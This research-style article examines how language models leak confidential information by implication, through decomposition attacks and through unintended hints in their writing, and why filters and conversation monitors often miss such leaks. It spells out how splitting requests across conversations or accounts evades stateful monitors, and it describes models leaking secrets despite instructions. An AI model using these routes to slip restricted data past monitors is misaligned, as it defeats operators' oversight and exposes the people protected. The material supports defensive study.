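# How Language Models Leak Restricted Information by Implication, and Whether Monitors Catch It

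## What filters and monitors check, and what they can miss

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to a user's prompt. Restricted content is whatever a model's policy or instructions forbid it to give a particular user. Some restrictions come from the developer and apply to nearly everyone, such as the ban on instructions for making weapons. Others come from a business that has built a product on the model and wants to keep a price, a diagnosis or a personnel file from the wrong person. Developers train the model to refuse requests for restricted content, and they add filters and monitors, which are separate systems that read prompts and answers and can flag or block them. A check that looks for the restricted content in the words of a prompt or an answer can fail, because a model can give the content away without those words.

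Take a company that uses an assistant to handle job applications. The assistant has the exam results on file, and the company has instructed it not to tell hiring managers who passed. A candidate named Dana scored 50, and the pass mark is 60. A manager asks how Dana did in the exam, and the assistant replies that she arrived on time and wrote neatly. The reply is true and does not mention the result. The manager still concludes that Dana failed, since nobody with a good result to report would talk about handwriting instead. (The conclusion is weaker if the manager knows about the instruction, because then the assistant would have dodged the question either way.)

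### Three routes to the same result

The remark about handwriting works by implicature, which is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. A listener recovers it by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. Any competent reader who also has the question can find the restricted content in the text. The same sentence would reveal nothing in reply to "Was Dana late?"

Now suppose the manager asks instead for the interview schedule, which the company allows. Dana is not on it. The manager has heard from a colleague that everyone who passes gets an interview, and concludes that Dana did not pass. This is a user-completed inference, a restricted conclusion that the user draws by combining permitted statements with what they already know. The conclusion exists only in the manager's head. Another manager who has not heard about the rule could read the same schedule and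 learn nothing about the exam.

The manager could also ask for the average score of all five candidates, which is 70, and a day later for the average of the four who applied from outside the company, which is 75. Dana is the only internal applicant. All five scores add up to 350 and the other four add up to 300, so her score is 50. Neither average is enough to work out anyone's score, so the restricted information is revealed only when the two are combined. Doing this on purpose is called a decomposition attack. The attacker asks for parts that each look permissible, then combines the answers to get a restricted result. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines it as a sequence of requests that together accomplish a harmful aim, though no single request does.

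The schedule and the averages pose different problems for a defender. A complete log of the manager's requests contains both averages, so a system that reads the log could do the subtraction. The schedule leak depends on what a colleague said in the corridor, which no log contains. Real cases mix these routes, and even the averages example does, because 50 means failure only to someone who knows the pass mark. Throughout, the words keep their ordinary meaning, without a cipher or hidden code.

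A model can also leak a secret when nobody asks about it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) describes a financial assistant told not to mention that its company is low on capital. In a report on an unrelated topic, the assistant uses phrases such as "running out of money", which a reader may notice. In their experiments, Holtzman and West gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, so a filter that searched for it would have passed them all. But when a second model was given a word and two stories, it identified the story that belonged to that word up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

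The company could restrict the schedule and the averages too, but other people need them. Information with both legitimate and harmful uses is called dual-use, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) also applies the term to prompts whose intent is unclear. To study such prompts, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays fixed and only the apparent intent changes, from benign through dual-use to malicious. Across 20 models, answers that discussed a dual-use prompt's topic in general terms but left out the procedure were still often unsafe, because a general account can expose a mechanism or a weak point.

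An analyst writing a recruitment report might ask for the average for external applicants. This is a matched benign request, meaning that an honest user asks for the same thing an attacker needs as one part of a harmful task. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that filters cannot distinguish the analyst from the attacker by classifying the current request better, because their requests can be identical.

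### The checks along the way

A request typically goes through an input filter first. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that reads the user's prompt before the model does, so it can check only the request and not the answer. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, with a score for each category of harm. Depending on the scores, the application then lets the prompt through, blocks it, routes it to a larger model, asks the user for clarification, logs it or passes it to a person.

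The next safeguard is the model's training to refuse. In the exam example, the model is also the only component that has both the secret and the instruction to keep it. Some services intervene while the model is still writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue.

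An output filter checks the model's answer before the user receives it. The simplest kind checks only the answer, while an exchange classifier, such as the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates the answer together with the prompt and conversation that produced it. After a detection, the system can block the answer or steer the reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions steering the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that governs the model's behavior.

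A conversation monitor has more text to check. OpenAI scans the messages of every conversation in two tiers. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model matches the response to a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Checking the whole conversation helps because, in the company's tests on self-harm and violence, typically no single message revealed the user's intent but the conversation as a whole could. The classifier passes on only those two topics, so the system would miss a leak about Dana's exam. A business needs its own checks to protect other kinds of secrets.

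The last check is a review of the account. At OpenAI, accounts that reach set risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a person, who can restrict or ban them. One customer of OpenAI's programming interface may serve thousands of end users, so customers can attach an identifier to each user's traffic. OpenAI can then act against one person instead of the whole application. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that its faster real-time classifiers may have let through.

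Applied to the exam, the stages have this much to work with:

| Stage | Remark about handwriting | Interview schedule | Two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The question about Dana, no answer yet | An ordinary request | One request at a time |
| Output filter | The remark without the question | A list of names | One number at a time |
| Conversation monitor | Question and remark together | The list, without the manager's own knowledge | Both, if the manager asked in one conversation |
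| Account review | The same, plus the manager's other sessions | The same gap | Both, unless the manager used two accounts |

The upper and lower rows differ in memory. A stateless monitor judges each request alone, while a stateful one keeps evidence from earlier requests and could store the first average until the second arrived. But a stateful monitor can use only the records that the operator can link. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation starts from nothing when the user opens a new one. The standard design scores one context at a time, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) say in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that, by design, it cannot detect misuse that shows only across many accounts. OpenAI's separate monitor for misbehavior by the model itself cannot link certain API requests into one history because they carry no lasting conversation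 identifier. For misuse, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does mention automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

### Recall, false positive rate and attack success rate

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose the hiring assistant receives 1,010 conversations, of which 10 are attempts to get exam results and 1,000 are ordinary. If the monitor flags 8 of the 10 and 50 of the 1,000, its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. A reviewer would then have 58 flagged conversations to read, and 50 of them, or 86%, would be harmless. At the same recall and false positive rate, that percentage would be higher if attacks were rarer.

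Neither figure means much alone, because a monitor usually produces a score and the operator picks the threshold. A lower threshold flags more harmful conversations but also more harmless ones. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate of at most 10%. On their transcripts of decomposition attacks, a monitor that read only the assistant's current message flagged 78% of the harmful cases within that limit, and one that read the conversation so far flagged 96%. A 10% limit is loose for a live service, since it would allow the monitor to interrupt 100,000 of every million harmless conversations. Sun and colleagues limit false positives to 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

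Results also depend on whether a study counts individual requests or whole attack campaigns. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught once the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. A campaign of twenty requests therefore counts as caught even if the monitor denies only the last, so they also report how many turns the attacker gets before the first flag.

Both automated safeguards and account reviews produce false positives. The biology safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had been switching users to a less capable model over everyday health and classroom questions. Anthropic changed the safeguards in August 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut such switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000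 bans. That is about one appeal in ten, but it does not give a false positive rate, because most of the banned users never appealed and the bans cover every kind of violation.

Attack success rate is the share of an attacker's attempts that a judge, human or automated, counts as successes. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a closely related figure, the share of harmful prompts that got an answer. With a check on inputs alone, 47 of 720 did (6.5%). Adding a check on selected answers lowered the number to 40 (5.6%) but raised the number of legitimate prompts refused from 4 to 10 out of 250. This kind of test labels each prompt harmful or legitimate in advance. The manager's two requests for averages would be labeled legitimate, so answering both would count in the guardrail's favor.

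### What a search for forbidden text leaves out

An attack success rate is only useful if success is defined well. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd criterion, under which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this precise definition without error, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

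The usual criterion is far more sensible but has a gap. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this criterion with a set *T*(*q*) of forbidden outputs for each prompt *q*. The attack scores 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 otherwise. For the exam, the set would contain "Dana failed", "Dana scored 50" and their paraphrases, but not the remark about handwriting, the schedule or either average. After four answers the attack success rate is still zero, although the manager has learned the result three times. Glukhov and colleagues propose instead to measure success by what such a user, an inferential adversary, learns.

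Enlarging the forbidden set could preserve the old measure for some leaks, but not all. It could work for the remark about handwriting, because the judge in Chouldechova and colleagues' account receives the prompt along with the response, and a broader criterion could cover what the answer implies. The schedule is harder because the same list would have to be forbidden for a manager who knows the interview rule and permitted for one who does not. A judge that scores one answer at a time can't score the averages correctly in every case. Adding either number to the forbidden set would penalize the model whenever it gives that number to an honest analyst, while leaving both out would score the leak at zero.

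## How a listener works out what was not said

The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term "implicature" in lectures he gave at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that people in a conversation usually share some purpose, even if it is only to pass the time. They therefore expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at each point, which he calls the cooperative principle. Under it he lists more specific rules, the maxims, in four groups:

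- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners assume that speakers follow the maxims. When a remark seems to break one, the listener looks for a belief that would make the speaker cooperative after all. Grice's best-known example resembles the remark about Dana's handwriting. A teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and the letter mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader reasons that the teacher knows the student's work and that an employer wants to hear about it, and that a teacher who did not want to help would not have written at all. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the student is no good at philosophy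 but is reluctant to write it.

The listener's conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations. Someone who asks where a friend lives and hears "somewhere in the South of France" gets less than they wanted, but will probably conclude that the speaker does not know the town. A speaker can also break a maxim quietly to mislead, or openly refuse to cooperate by saying "my lips are sealed". An open refusal removes the assumption of cooperation that an implicature depends on, although the refusal may itself be a clue.

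Grice also lists what a listener needs for this reasoning: the ordinary meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that the speaker and listener share all of this. An output filter that reads only the answer lacks the context.

### Implicature and entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Dana scored 50 and needed 60 to pass" entails that Dana did not pass, so nobody can add "but she passed" without contradicting themselves. An implicature, however, can be false even when the statement that suggests it is true. If the assistant says only that Dana arrived on time and wrote neatly, it implies that she did badly. It could then add that she got the best mark of the year, which would remove the implicature without contradicting anything it had said. Grice calls this cancelling the implicature.

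A common type is the scalar implicature. "Some candidates passed" usually conveys that not all of them did, because a speaker who knew that all had passed would have said "all". The speaker can cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, they all did". But in reply to "Do you know whether everyone passed?", "some did" suggests that the speaker does not know about the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* makes this point and also notes that an implicature, though usually not entailed by the words, sometimes is. For example, a mathematician might tell you that Tom is 67 to convey that his age is a prime number, which the words entail.

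Grice observed that what a speaker says can be true while the implicature is false, so a filter that checks only the stated facts will not detect what an answer implies. He also observed that most implicatures depend on what the speaker says rather than how they word it, so rewording an answer usually does not remove the hint. For example, "Dana was punctual and has tidy handwriting" gives the manager the same hint as the earlier wording. To remove it, the assistant would have to talk about something else or cancel the implicature.

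Grice's account is better at justifying an implicature that someone has already noticed than at predicting one. On his account, "some athletes smoke" implies that not all do, because "all athletes smoke" would be a stronger claim. "Several athletes smoke" would also be stronger, so "some" should imply "not several", but people rarely mean that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this overgeneration among the theory's serious difficulties. Another is that speakers with opposed interests also produce implicatures. A defendant who answers a question about a bank robbery with "I took my mother to the hospital that day" implies that he was elsewhere, even if no one in court expects him to cooperate.

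### The inference as a calculation

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) turned this reasoning into a calculation, now known as the rational speech act model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents the model as three layers: a listener who takes words literally, a speaker who anticipates that listener's interpretation, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about that speaker.

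Suppose another candidate, Lena, has passed either only the first of two exams or both, and the manager considers these outcomes equally likely. The assistant can reply "she passed the first" or "she passed both".

**The literal listener** rules out whatever the words make false:

*L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × ⟦*u*⟧(*s*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *u* is the reply, and *P*(*s*) is the probability the listener gave to *s* before the reply. The term ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) is 1 if the reply is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the listener computes the right-hand side for every state and then divides each result by the total. "She passed the first" is true whether she passed only one or both, so each state gets 0.5 × 1 and the literal listener's probability for "only one" stays at 0.50. After "she passed both", the probability of "both" is 1.

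**The speaker** knows the true state and prefers replies that lead the literal listener to it:

*S*(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α × [log *L*₀(*s* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)])

*C*(*u*) is the cost of a reply, such as its length, and α is the speaker's rationality, or how strongly the speaker favors the most useful reply. With α = 1 and no costs, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker chooses each reply with probability proportional to *L*₀(*s* | *u*). If Lena passed both exams, "she passed the first" has weight 0.5 and "she passed both" has weight 1. Dividing by the total of 1.5 gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. If she passed only one, "she passed both" is false and has weight 0, so the speaker always says "she passed the first".

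**The pragmatic listener** works backward from the reply to the state that probably produced it:

*L*₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*(*u* | *s*)

After "she passed the first", the state "only one" gets a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 1/2, and "both" gets 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6. The weights sum to 2/3, so the listener's probability that she passed only one exam rises from 0.50 to (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75, although the reply never mentioned the second exam. A more rational speaker is less likely to leave out the better news, so the inference is stronger at higher α, reaching 0.83 at α = 2 and 0.94 at α = 4.

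Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula corresponds to three of Grice's four groups of maxims. It gives no weight to false replies (Quality), more weight to more specific replies (Quantity), and less weight to replies that take more effort (Manner). The basic model has no counterpart to the fourth, Relation, although extended versions let the listener be unsure which question the speaker is addressing.

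Frank and Goodman tested the model with sets of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. One group of participants bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group was told the speaker's word, such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant. To estimate the starting probabilities, Frank and Goodman told a third group of 276 people only that the speaker had used a word they did not know. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the second group's bets, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was still 0.87 without the easy cases, in which the model predicted 0 or 100.

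Those participants had a handful of possible words to consider. Real conversation has no such list, and the result can depend heavily on which alternatives are included. If the assistant could also reply "she passed only the first", with no penalty for the longer reply, the inference about Lena would disappear. A speaker would then have a more precise reply available in either state and would say "she passed the first" a third of the time in both, which returns the pragmatic listener to 0.50. Penalizing the longer reply restores part of the effect. A monitor calculating what an answer implies would therefore have to guess which other answers the user thought were available.

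### One sentence, several readers

Readers also differ in what they know. The following table applies the same formulas to four managers who all read "she passed the first". The third knows that Lena is a strong candidate, and the fourth knows that the assistant may report only the first exam's result.

| Reader | Probability of "only one" before the reply | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.50 | 0.50 |
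| Assumes a helpful speaker | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Assumes a helpful speaker, expects Lena to do well | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Knows that the assistant may report only the first exam | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The manager who expects Lena to do well still thinks she probably passed both exams, and puts the probability that she failed one at 0.25. A judge who asked only whether this manager now believes that Lena failed an exam would find no leak. Scontras and colleagues compare a listener's belief with what the literal meaning alone would have supported. By that standard the reply did convey something, because it raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.25. The last manager learns nothing, because the assistant would have given the same reply whether or not Lena had failed an exam. That protection depends on the manager knowing about the restriction. A manager who thinks the restriction is as likely as not to exist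 puts the probability that Lena failed an exam at 0.60.

Common ground is what speakers and listeners both know and assume they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* traces the term to Grice's 1967 lectures. Common ground distinguishes an implicature from a user-completed inference. The manager who worked out Dana's result from the interview schedule used knowledge that the assistant did not share, so by Grice's definition the assistant implied nothing. The distinction is hard to make in practice, because an assistant trained on huge amounts of text may have a good idea of how hiring usually works.

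The same words can convey different messages in different contexts. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) builds a test around such cases. When a father sternly asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he is telling her to stop and do it. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she is letting them know that she hasn't done hers.

### Why a speaker can disown an implicature

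Suppose the company now forbids the assistant to imply exam results, and a reviewer has to decide whether the remark about handwriting and punctuality breaks the rule. The remark is true, and punctuality could be part of how a candidate did. The reviewer may be fairly sure what the remark implied but still find it hard to prove.

People exploit this difficulty. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, analyze a driver who has run a red light and does not know whether the police officer is honest. The driver can accept the ticket, openly offer a bribe, or hint at one by suggesting that they could take care of it here. Let *q* be the share of honest officers, *c*₀ the cost of the bribe, *c*₁ the cost of the ticket and *c*₂ the cost of an arrest. The expected costs are:

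- **Saying nothing:** *c*₁
- **Hinting:** *q* × *c*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *c*₀
- **Offering openly:** *q* × *c*₂ + (1 − *q*) × *c*₀

A driver facing a $200 ticket can offer no bribe, hint at one or offer one openly. If half of the officers are honest, the bribe is $50 and an arrest is equivalent to losing $5,000, the average costs are $200 for offering no bribe, $125 for hinting and $2,525 for offering openly. Hinting is cheapest because a corrupt officer takes the money, while an honest one only writes the ticket.

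This result holds only if the honest officer lets the hint pass, and Pinker and colleagues explain why that is plausible. Both officers may understand the driver equally well, but only the honest one would have to prove what the driver meant. Innocent drivers make similar remarks, so an arrest based on a hint could fail in court and expose the officer to a charge of false arrest.

Like the honest officer, a monitor that enforces a rule against implied leaks has to judge ambiguous remarks. The remark about handwriting would be harmless in reply to a different question. If the monitor flags every such remark, it will interrupt innocent conversations, but if it waits for proof, it will miss most hints. The manager doesn't need proof, and a probability of 0.75 may be enough to drop a candidate.

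A speaker can successfully deny a hint even when everyone involved understood it. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, gives the example of Henry II of England, who reportedly asked in 1170 whether no one would rid him of a meddlesome priest. After his knights killed the Archbishop of Canterbury, the king denied that he had meant to incite murder. According to Camp, listeners work out a hint using unstated assumptions specific to the occasion. The speaker can later pretend that different assumptions applied, under which the words were harmless. The listeners know otherwise but have trouble proving it to anyone who was not there.

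Fricker and Camp disagree about how far this protection extends. Fricker, a philosopher whom Camp quotes, says it is possible to hold a speaker to a statement but never to an insinuation, because the meaning of an insinuation depends on private intentions. Camp argues that a speaker is responsible for what a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to understand, and that a denial fails if every reasonable reading carries the message. Her standard suits a rule for language models better, because a reviewer can apply it without settling what, if anything, the model intended. But the reviewer still has to reconstruct what the user knew. Grice describes two people who speak obscurely in front of a child so that they understand each other and the child does not. A monitor without the relevant background knowledge may likewise miss what a model conveys to a user.

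### How well language models draw the inference

To recognize an implied leak, a monitor must draw the same conclusion the user would. Many monitors are language models, so tests of how models understand implicature give some idea of how monitors will perform, although the tests below do not use models as monitors.

Early results were poor for most kinds of model. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, gave models a choice between two readings of an implicature. Models did significantly worse than humans if they were trained only to predict text, trained further on conversations, or trained on instructions written once for a whole benchmark. Models trained with a separate instruction for each example did much better. The best model trained only to predict text would have needed at least five times as many parameters to match them.

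*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models with human readers and found that the larger ones still came closer to human interpretations. A Korean study, *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025), attributes models' trouble with indirect requests and other directives to their strong reliance on literal meaning. A monitor with this weakness would take the remark about handwriting literally and let it through. The advantage of larger models is a problem for defenders, because a model that checks all traffic has to be cheap to run, and cheap models tend to be small.

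Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, assembled 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up that cancels it. They counted a model as recognizing an implicature if it gave the implied belief a higher probability than its negation. For people, they used ratings of how likely the belief was.

| Source of the implicature | Humans | Best model |
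|---|---|---|
| "Some" used to convey "not all" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Invented two-turn dialogues | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Real telephone conversations | 0.78 | 0.60 |

On the telephone conversations, every model but one scored below chance. The high scores on "some" are less impressive than they look, because two models got every one of those items right without seeing the sentence. They may have relied on what is usually true instead of on what the speaker conveyed. That wouldn't work for a leak about a particular person, since general knowledge doesn't reveal whether Dana passed.

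Models also had trouble revising their judgments. On the telephone conversations, the best model both recognized the implicature and became less confident after the cancellation in 40% of cases, compared with 72% for humans. GPT-5.4 kept its judgment in 96% of cases when the next remark was irrelevant, but updated correctly in only 32% when the remark strengthened or cancelled the implied belief. This figure may understate how well it handled strengthening, because the researchers estimated its confidence by asking it ten times, and a model that has already answered "true" all ten times cannot register as more confident.

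In the recognition test the implied belief was always the right answer, so a model that accepted every suggestion would have scored 100%. In effect, the test measured recall but not false positives. Arai and Ren give a better idea of false positives. They showed models a question, a context and five possible messages, all of which would fit the question in some context. On 400 difficult items, 12 models scored between 45% and 67%, compared with 88% for humans. The gap is partly due to selection, since Arai and Ren favored items on which models and people had tended to disagree.

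The models' mistakes often came from reading too much into the context. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Models repeatedly picked hostile readings that people rejected, and they gave too much weight to incidental details. A monitor that made these mistakes would flag innocent answers. Telling GPT-5 Nano, a small model, to reason step by step about the speaker's intention raised its accuracy on the full set of items from 41% to 73%, but similar instructions did little for larger models.

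The newest OpenAI model in these tests was GPT-5.4, which predates GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do better. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026) reports that dividing the task into steps, with a language model evaluating the assumptions behind each reading, predicted human interpretations more accurately than a single prompt. The advantage also held for older, weaker models such as GPT-3.5, which suggests that a monitor built on a weaker model could also benefit. Such a monitor would still need information that the exam result is confidential before it could check whether a remark about handwriting reveals the result.

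## Secrets that show through a model's writing and refusals

Suppose the hiring assistant has Dana's failed exam on file, and a manager asks it to write a welcome speech for new recruits. The speech does not mention Dana or exams, but it dwells on setbacks and second chances, which the assistant's speeches usually don't. The exam result is in the model's input and has influenced its choice of theme, though the assistant is not deliberately hinting at anything.

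This leak resembles a poker player's trembling hand. An opponent who has noticed that the hand trembles over good cards can profit from it without supposing that the player wants to communicate anything. The leak is not an implicature in Grice's sense, because the speech does what the manager wanted and the manager has no reason to look for a further meaning. The assistant also could not cancel the leak by saying that it meant nothing by the theme, since the reader was not relying on what it meant.

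A reader can still use the pragmatic listener's formula without assuming that the model is cooperating. The formula works just as well if the reader estimates the speaker's probabilities by observing how often the model writes about second chances with and without a failed exam in its files.

Researchers use the term semantic leakage when irrelevant content in a prompt shifts what the model writes. The effect can extend to text about people other than the one the content describes. One prompt in *Guilt by Association* (2026) includes the fact that Henry likes koalas and ends partway through a sentence about Michael's favorite food. Irrelevant facts like this influenced the completions, so a note about Dana could affect what the assistant writes about another candidate.

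### Stories written around a secret word

Holtzman and West measured this effect in experiments with secret words. A model wrote the stories, and a guesser, usually the same model, matched a secret word to one of two stories. The 15 words included "violin", "patience" and "invoice", and the stories were about 450 words long, on any subject. The guesser saw each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever story comes first. In a harder test, it read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

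When the secret was "violin", one writer described a character who finds a stringed instrument and a bow. When it was "lighthouse", another wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. The first two results columns below show the guesser's accuracy in the two-story test, where chance is 50%. The last column shows how many times the guesser named the exact word under the "do not reveal" instruction.

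| Model | "Do not reveal the word" | "Avoid anything associated with it" | Word named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 |

These figures are for secrets in the system prompt. When the secret was in the user's message, accuracy rose for all five models that Holtzman and West tested this way, reaching 94% for DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4.6 matched more of DeepSeek's stories than DeepSeek itself did (87% compared with 78%), so a model that checks its own writing for hints may underestimate what a stronger model could find.

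The guesser was right less than half the time on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reliably wrong guesses also carry information, because a reader who knew about the pattern could pick the other story. But the effect is small, and DeepSeek scored exactly 50% on GPT-5.4's stories, so the evidence that these two models leak under the ordinary instruction is weak.

The pattern is much clearer under the stronger instruction, which told writers to avoid every theme, image or word associated with the secret, and they overcorrected. With "patience" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety. The guesser then rejected the right story because it seemed less related to the word than an arbitrary story would. It was right only 9% of the time on GPT-5.4's stories, so someone who reversed its choices would have been right 91% of the time. To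 know to reverse them, a reader has to know that the model is avoiding something. When Holtzman and West told the guesser to look for conspicuous gaps, its accuracy rose above chance for Claude Opus 4.6 (60%) and Grok 4 (70%) but stayed below 50% for the other four models they tested.

The stronger instruction did help against a reader with no candidate word in mind. Across the seven models, the guesser named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. This protection is useful when the secret could be almost anything, but less useful for an exam result, where the manager has only two possibilities to compare.

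Short jokes did not leak in the two-choice test. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. For the other four, it told the library joke that it always told when it had no secret. If this pattern is stable, someone who knows it could infer from the atom joke that the model has a secret and that the secret is not one of those four words. The guesser could not do this because it had not seen the model's other jokes.

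Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly. It set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse under the stronger instruction, but used a hospital waiting room when the secret was "lighthouse".

How much a model leaks depends less on the length of the text than on how freely the model can choose what to write. For two models, jokes as long as the stories leaked about as much as the stories did, while five-paragraph essays, which have a fixed structure, leaked only for Llama 4. A company could reduce leaks by having its assistant fill in a standard template wherever free composition is unnecessary.

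Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84% accuracy. In the Gemma 3 family, accuracy rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend better to the system prompt and can write a wider variety of stories, which gives the secret more choices to influence. Small models may also be worse at inferring the secret from a story, which could explain part of the difference if each model guessed from its own stories, as in the main experiment.

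Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the writer to focus on a second word to draw its attention away from the secret one. For Llama 4, accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, but the decoy could be detected with 71% accuracy. The decoy helped Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek by 16 to 19 points but did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6. This fits their explanation that a model has to attend to a word to avoid it, and that whatever it attends to affects its writing.

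It is uncertain how far this carries over to business secrets. The prompts contained little except the secret and the task, whereas a real assistant has pages of other material that might weaken the secret's effect on its output. Accuracy also depended on the choice of words, falling to between 60% and 70% for the four leakiest models when Holtzman and West drew nouns at random from a frequency list.

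### Numbers that a model avoids

The guesser in those experiments had no training on the writer's habits. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested a reader with such training in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They gave eight models a random number to keep private, then made ordinary requests, many of which called for other numbers. All eight refused every direct request for the secret. To train the reader, the researchers ran the same models with secrets they had chosen, so they knew the number behind each response. A small language model then learned to infer the number from the response.

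With two-digit secrets, the reader recovered every test number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered 82% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with a one in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly. The 82% depended on adapting each request to the digits already recovered, and it fell to 44% with fixed requests. With eight digits, the reader recovered at best 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did not leak secrets of four or more digits. All these figures are for the most revealing type of request. Requests for open-ended prose revealed almost nothing.

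Fairoze and colleagues propose that models protect a secret number by avoiding it, which they call suppression. Suppose a model's secret is the digit 7, and a user asks it for 50 random digits. If the model chooses evenly among the other nine digits, the chance that any of them is also missing is about 2.5%, so a reader can almost always identify the secret as the only missing digit. Real models avoid the secret less completely and favor some numbers over others, so the reader has to learn how each model usually picks numbers.

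Two findings support this explanation. When the context also held other numbers of the same length, the reader did no better than chance on them, even for models whose protected number it could recover. More forceful instructions made some secrets easier to recover. The reader identified 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits under a long, formal confidentiality policy, but only 5% under a one-line request to keep the number private. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 62% and 17%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. A company can't simply drop the instruction, because without it a model might give the number to anyone who asked.

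Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models. The order among the leaky models is unclear. For example, GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret more than Claude Opus 4.6 but leaked less.

Fairoze and colleagues gave models a one-digit secret and 178 prompts from real users, then deleted every digit from the replies. A program that used a numerical summary of each reply's meaning still identified Claude Opus 4.6's secret in 61% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. For GPT-5.4, a program that used the length of the replies reached 41%. Avoiding the secret number also does not obviously explain these results. The test had only 80 cases per model, but it suggests that masking numbers would not stop the leak.

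### A trained reader against a judge of the text

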